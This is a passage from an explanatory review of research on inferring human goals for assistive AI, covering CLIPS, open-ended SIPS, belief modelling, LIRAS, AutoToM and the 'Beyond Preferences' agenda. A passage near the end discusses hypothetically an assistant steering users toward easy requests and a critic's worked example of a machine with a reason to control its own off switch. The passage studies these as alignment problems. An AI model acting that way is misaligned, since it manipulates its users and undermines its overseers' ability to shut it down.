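The team tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In a typical household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, and the robot has to infer that it should bring three of each. Many instructions were deliberately vague or incomplete. The team compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions and, on the maze problems, with GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images. A hundred people each judged 15 maze problems, choosing which gems were the likely goals and how the robot could best help.

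| Maze problems | Probability on the true goal | Share of the right help chosen | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people: goals | Correlation with people: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

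Guessing among the four gems would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so actions alone were almost useless at the moment of the instruction. CLIPS agreed with the average human judgment of the goal more closely than most participants did; the median participant's correlation with that average was 0.85. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone. Assistants that took the maze instructions literally, accepting any key or door that fitted the words, needed plans about one and a half times as long.

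In these tests the robot stopped learning once it had heard the instruction. When it could keep learning, the version without language produced maze plans only 15 per cent longer than those of the original CLIPS, down from 68 per cent, and household plans 3 per cent longer, down from 30. An instruction therefore mainly lets the robot start helping earlier. CLIPS itself gained little from further learning. Its household plans became 12 per cent longer on average because, in one problem, the robot and the person kept reacting to each other without making progress.

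In these experiments, the robot assisted a simulated person, and the human participants only judged scenes. The program playing that person followed a joint plan for its true goal, much as CLIPS assumes people do, and departed from that plan only when the robot seemed to be acting at random. The measured savings therefore show how much CLIPS can help someone who fits its model. Each goal came from a list of 4 in the maze and 6 to 12 in the household. The researchers chose by hand which actions were worth mentioning and how to speed up planning in each setting, and they derived the cost estimates for the household themselves.

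### Language models then and now

The GPT-4V result dates from 2023. The model saw only the last frame of each scene, while people watched the whole animation. It also had no worked examples, whereas the language model inside CLIPS had 18 for the maze. Many of its errors came from misreading the picture, such as inventing labels for keys and overlooking which gems were behind which doors. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues suggested that a strong language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the maze.

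They built CLIPS on the premise that language models are good with language but unreliable at planning and at reasoning about other minds. The premise is out of date for planning. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in PDDL, the language CLIPS also uses. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. In an updated version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, and still solved 231 when random strings replaced all meaningful names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that adding a formal planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on a standard planning benchmark, but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97 per cent of the tasks.

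Conventional planners still have two advantages that matter to CLIPS, which has to estimate costs for every goal at every turn. They are much better at finding the shortest plan, though any working plan counted in the 360 tasks, and they often need only seconds on one processor core.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) includes the closest test to the original for reasoning about minds. Zhi-Xuan and Tenenbaum are among its senior authors. Their system, LIRAS, uses a language model to write the PDDL description and the model of the agent, which the CLIPS team had written by hand, and then infers goals with an extension of SIPS. On 30 two-player mazes, OpenAI's o3 correlated with human judgments at 0.81, LIRAS at 0.78 and GPT-4o at 0.36. So by mid-2025, a general-purpose model already did about as well as LIRAS on this kind of puzzle.

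o3 still trailed LIRAS on some tasks. When the instructions said that keys could be reused, o3 fell to 0.52, while LIRAS scored 0.75. In a task about a student choosing between food trucks, some of them out of sight, o3 scored 0.52 on the student's beliefs and 0.45 on their desires, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for LIRAS. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model inside LIRAS, also did much worse when it had to draw the inferences itself from the same symbolic description, so the Bayesian step contributed to LIRAS's accuracy.

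Language models also handle unclear requests much better than the GPT-4V result suggests. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested them on 20 scenarios in Doors, Keys and Gems, 12 of which had incomplete or ambiguous instructions. With seven worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), GPT-5 predicted almost perfectly where someone would look for an object that had moved in their absence. Adults in an earlier study had let their own knowledge of the object's location influence their answers.

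Some recent evidence supports the other side. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) reports that language models struggle to cooperate through conversation when each partner knows different things, but the models it tested include small ones such as GPT-5.4-mini. Scores from 2025 may also poorly predict how newer models would do on the CLIPS problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues wrote, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. This evidence is only indirect, because those tasks don't measure how well a model infers another person's goal.

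The Bayesian structure can still be useful as language models improve, because the models can work inside it. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model replaces the planner in inverse planning. It predicts what a person would do under each possible goal, and the robot updates its posterior over goals by comparing these predictions with what the person did.

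### Other ways to solve an assistance game

CLIPS makes an assistance game manageable by fixing a model of the person in advance and then finding a good response to it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach but learns both the model and the response from data. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose where to place or remove blocks. If the assistant has built the walls too high and the person knocks off one block, it removes the other extra blocks.

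Human participants needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also criticise models of people that rest on planning alone, and cite CLIPS as an example. In their game, simulated people trained only to reach the goal efficiently predicted real players' actions poorly. The best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded play, and 18 sessions with five people provided enough recordings. They did not test the CLIPS model itself, but their result is a good reason to doubt savings measured only with a simulated planner. Their assistant, however, cannot follow spoken or written instructions. It also learned from a large collection of houses in a game where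 anyone can undo a misplaced block, whereas a robot that uses the last key on the wrong door cannot undo the mistake.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) mathematically analyze a setting where a person chooses actions partly to inform a robot, and the robot expects this. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

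Suppose the person puts a block at the side. An ordinary inverse planner assigns this action a probability of 1 if the person wants the first shape and 1/2 if they want the second. If the first shape had a prior of b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2 this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape for a person who wants the first. That person cannot prevent this, because putting their own block on top would be wrong too. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, since both placements are rational for the second shape.

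A robot that expects the person to teach it reasons differently. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this by putting the block on top, with no extra effort, so the robot concludes that a person who didn't do this must want the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when each goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra effort, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game. Computing the strategy takes no longer than planning with a known goal.

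Few tasks are likely to meet that condition exactly, and the paper tests the method only in calculations on the two-shape example. The method also depends on the person cooperating. Someone who wants the second shape but puts the first block at the side without thinking about the robot will get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds to what the person does, whereas the ordinary robot, if its prior is strong enough, builds the same shape whatever the person does. CLIPS is in between, because it assumes that people speak to inform the robot but move only to carry out the plan.

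## 2024–2026: Hundreds of goals, mistaken beliefs and human values

SIPS and CLIPS pick from a list of goals that a researcher wrote beforehand, and no list in their tests had more than 20 entries. They also assume the person knows where everything is, and someone has to write out the rules of each new task by hand. From 2024 on, Zhi-Xuan and collaborators worked on each of these limits. Zhi-Xuan also argued that even perfect goal inference would be only part of learning what people value.

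### Coming up with the goal

In Block Words, nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words. Exact inference has to plan for each one, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of words. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, including Mansinghka and Tenenbaum, suggested that people avoid this work by looking at the part of the word already built and thinking of ways to finish it.

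Their program, open-ended SIPS, does the following after each move:

1. Draw a few words that would complete the tower the person has just touched, using a model of which letters tend to follow which. If the tower looks nothing like a word, consider whether the person only wanted a block underneath.
2. For each new word, simulate how someone spelling it would have planned from the start.
3. Give the word a weight of P/Q. P is the joint probability of the word and everything the person has done so far, and Q is the probability that step 1 would propose that word.
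4. Update the weights of words left over from earlier moves.
5. Resample down to a fixed number of words, which can be as low as two.

Dividing by Q keeps a word from being favored just because the letter model proposes it often. Suppose the person puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*. The letter model proposes "pink" with probability 0.4 and "sink" with probability 0.2, and P is 0.001 for both. Their weights are then 0.0025 and 0.005. "Pink" is proposed twice as often but has half the weight each time, so on average the two words get the same total weight.

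Now the person takes a *t* off the *s* block and puts it on *p*. A program that only completes words would still rate *p* as a good letter to put in front of "ink". But someone spelling "pink" would need that *p* next, and the move has just buried it. If the move has a probability of 0.05 under "pink" and 0.5 under "sink", the odds of "sink" over "pink" rise tenfold, and "pink" will probably disappear when the program resamples.

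Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this on 16 scenarios, each with 145 to 807 possible words. A hundred people each watched eight scenarios and typed their guesses, which they could add to or delete at every pause. The overlap score in the table is 1 when two sets of guesses are identical and 0 when they have no word in common.

| | Overlap with people's guesses | Average probability on the true word |
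|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 samples | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 10 samples | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Completing words only | 0.30–0.32 | 0.13–0.14 |

The version with two samples came closest to people's guesses, but the differences between models are small, and the researchers had tuned the settings to match those same guesses. A rough sampler put more probability on the true word than exact inference did. This can happen because exact inference is exact only for the word frequencies and planner that the model assumes, and the experimenters picked the words to create particular kinds of puzzle.

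The scenarios built like the "pink" example are better evidence that people check whether a guess explains the actions. In these, people gave the true word a probability of 0.18, while word completion alone gave it 0.13 to 0.16. People also held on to wrong guesses for a while, such as "atom" and "custom" when someone built "tom" on the way to "mother", and so did the two-sample version. The researchers left out about a fifth of all responses, mostly from participants who never deleted a guess. Those participants had probably misunderstood the task, though a few may really have been unwilling to drop a guess.

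Accuracy was low for everyone, partly because the average includes early pauses, when dozens of words still fit. A helper could rarely act with confidence on inferences this uncertain. The method also depends on knowing which subgoals go together. A dictionary provides this information for words, but nothing comparable exists for kitchens or offices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped to extract it from language models in future work.

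### What the person doesn't know

Suppose someone who needs a key walks to a box, opens it and finds it empty. A helper who already knew the box was empty, and assumed the person did too, would take these actions as evidence that the person wanted something else.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, put keys in closed boxes but assumed for simplicity that the player knew what was in them, so only the people watching had to guess. Across 18 scenarios and 100 participants, the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs.

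The same team, which included Mansinghka, then dropped that assumption in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024). In this model, the observer considers every combination of the player's goal, the true layout of the keys and the player's starting belief. Each belief divides three equal units of probability among the possible layouts, so with three layouts there are ten possible beliefs. When the player opens a box, the layouts that it rules out drop from the player's belief. The player then favours actions with a low expected cost over the remaining layouts. Like the robot in CLIPS, the modelled player never acts just to gain information, so it opens a box only to get a key.

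To test the model, the team had 42 people write sentences about what a player believed in 20 new scenarios, and kept 469 of the sentences. Two more groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated a selection of them. A small language model translated each sentence into a formula about probabilities. "Might" requires the player to give something a probability of at least 0.20, "likely" 0.70, "believes" 0.75 and "must" 0.95. The team fitted these thresholds to the ratings, but "likely", "believes" and "must" all amount to certainty in this experiment, because a player with three units of belief can never hold a probability between two-thirds and 1.

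In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3. Judging by both people's ratings and the model's estimates, it is then fairly plausible that the player thinks box 3 is empty. The player opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3. It now seems unlikely that the player thinks box 3 is empty. Confidence that the player thought so at the start also falls, but less sharply. The player may have been sure that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought box 2 was a better choice.

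Overall, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. A version that assumed the player's beliefs were true scored 0.10. That version is essentially the earlier model, which had scored 0.92 when the player knew where the keys were. A version that assumed the player moves towards the gem without planning to fetch keys scored 0.40. GPT-4o's best score was 0.52, when it was given a written description of each scene and people's ratings of the scenario's other sentences to learn from. That version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

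The drop to 0.10 is a strong reason for an assistant to keep track of what its user knows. But Ying and colleagues tested only an observer, which considered up to nearly 6,000 hypotheses and took up to 20 seconds per action. They say the method does not scale easily to larger sets of beliefs.

### Models written by language models

Ying and colleagues built LIRAS without Mansinghka. The same language model writes the PDDL description and reads each picture, one grid square at a time. The system discards code that doesn't run and tries again.

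The advantage shows when a single sentence in the instructions changes. In one maze, the agent ignores some nearby blue keys and heads for a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, this suggests that the agent wants gem B, because the nearby keys would have been more convenient for the other gems. If keys are reusable, the distant key will also open both doors on the way to gem A, so people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while the language models it was compared with still favoured B.

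In another task, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to pick up packages. LIRAS's estimates of how much the astronaut valued each package correlated with people's at 0.87, against 0.33 for OpenAI's o3. o3 did better on how hard each terrain was to cross, at 0.80 against 0.75. Overall, LIRAS was ahead on six of nine measures, some by very little. In the mazes, it predicted participants' judgments about as well as half of the participants predicted the other half, so a better model could hardly score higher on those tests.

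LIRAS still needs instructions that specify the possible actions and the size of the grid, whereas people pick up most rules without being told. Every scene also has to be a grid.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, go further in automating the model, though for questions about written stories and videos turned into text. Neither Mansinghka nor Zhi-Xuan was involved. A language model decides which mental states matter, suggests possible values for them and estimates all the probabilities. The program scores each model by

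U = −H − α × (number of mental states)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer has probability 1, and α is a small penalty for complexity. If the score is too low, the program adds another mental state or looks further back in the story.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them behind her back. The program must work out whether she believes they are fresh. Its initial model leaves out what she does next and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, below the cutoff of −0.693. The program therefore adds her goal and actions to the model. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is arranging the roses, which she probably wouldn't do if she thought they were damaged.

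Across five sets of questions, AutoToM answered 80.9 per cent correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it runs on, scored 63.4 per cent alone. Choosing the models' variables by hand raised AutoToM's score only slightly, to 82.7 per cent. The measure AutoToM uses to decide when to stop rewards certainty rather than accuracy, so the program can stop early with a confident mistake. It also has no planner. SIPS computes how a short-sighted person would act, whereas AutoToM relies on the language model's estimates. Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates go wrong when several hypotheses are similar.

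### Why preferences may not be enough

Human values are mostly harder to recognise once achieved than goals such as a gem, a word or a laid table. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), written without Mansinghka, Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticise a set of assumptions they call "preferentist": people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an aligned machine satisfies one person's preferences or some aggregate of everyone's.

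Part of the argument continues the work on mistakes. Boltzmann-rational models leave out the systematic ways in which people fall short, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend "resource rationality" instead, which explains errors as the result of using limited time and thought sensibly. They give SIPS as an example. A machine that reasons this way should give more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may also get round Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they plan. It does exclude the account in which people are perfectly bad at getting what they want, but only by assuming from the start that they are trying to get it. That assumption seems very good, but it doesn't come from the data.

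A deeper problem is that some values have no common scale. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would make it the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function gives each option a number, so it can't represent two options when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

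Preferences also leave out reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. Someone choosing a flat might first judge each one for quiet, cost and distance from family, then trade these off as far as they can, and finally pick one. A machine that observes only the final choice cannot tell which trade-off led to it, so it will be bad at guessing what the person would choose once their family moves away. The researchers therefore doubt that decisions alone reveal enough. They suggest taking the approximate meaning of words like "helpful" from language models and building it into a structured model of the person.

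This changes little for goal inference in small tasks. The paper accepts a single scale where people are willing to use one. CLIPS can reasonably average the number of steps needed to reach one gem or another, but it could not average over the two countries in the same way.

### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of its role, as a good human assistant would, rather than satisfy its user's preferences, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. This partly describes existing practice. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains the point, people who compare two chatbot answers for a training set are judging whether the answers meet certain criteria, not reporting what the eventual users want. *Position* (2026) also cites the argument with approval, as part of a broader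 case against training on raw human feedback.

Goal inference keeps its place in this picture, because judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating what the person was trying to do.

The paper's most technical proposal concerns assistants that move between many tasks. An assistant that adds up its rewards across tasks gains by steering users towards easy requests. The paper proposes giving it complete preferences within any fixed schedule of tasks and no preferences between schedules. It would then have no reason to prefer one task over another, or staying on over being switched off.

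Soon after the preprint appeared, a critic objected that a machine able to commit itself in advance would still interfere with its off switch. Suppose the machine can switch itself off and learns early whether a job will go well, which has a probability of 0.75. If it switches off half the time regardless, the job goes well in 37.5 per cent of cases and badly in 12.5 per cent. If it instead switches off whenever the job will go badly, and in a third of the other cases, it is still off half the time, but every job it finishes goes well. It prefers that outcome, so it has a reason to control its off switch. Zhi-Xuan replied that the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose work the proposal follows, had already acknowledged such cases as a limitation. According to the paper, it is unclear how to build such preferences into a machine at scale.

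*Beyond Preferences* is a research agenda and states that it does not aim to settle any single point. There is no working system that evaluates, commensurates and decides, and no experiment comparing one with an ordinary reward model. Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which extends the call for richer models of value to institutions.

### From puzzles to partners

Mansinghka, Zhi-Xuan and Tenenbaum contributed to a broader proposal by Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024). It calls for "thought partners" that build and reason with explicit models of both the person and the world, and presents this as an alternative way to scale up AI. It is a perspective article, so the evidence for its approach comes from studies like the ones above.

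In the doctoral thesis, Zhi-Xuan (2025) makes the stronger claim that this work demonstrates the "feasibility and scalability" of engineering cooperative machines from rational models. The claim of feasibility is fair for puzzles and simulated households. The evidence for scalability is thinner, because the hundreds of goals were words and the language model that CLIPS outperformed by a large margin was GPT-4V.

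The thesis also takes a step towards machines that learn norms. Its simulated agents assume that most of those around them follow shared rules while pursuing their own desires, and they infer the rules by watching how others act. They learn cooperative norms, such as limits on using a common resource, from orders of magnitude less data than agents without such a model. This applies inverse planning to a society's rules instead of one person's goal. But such an agent learns whatever rules its neighbours follow, fair or unfair, whereas *Beyond Preferences* calls for standards that the people affected would agree to.
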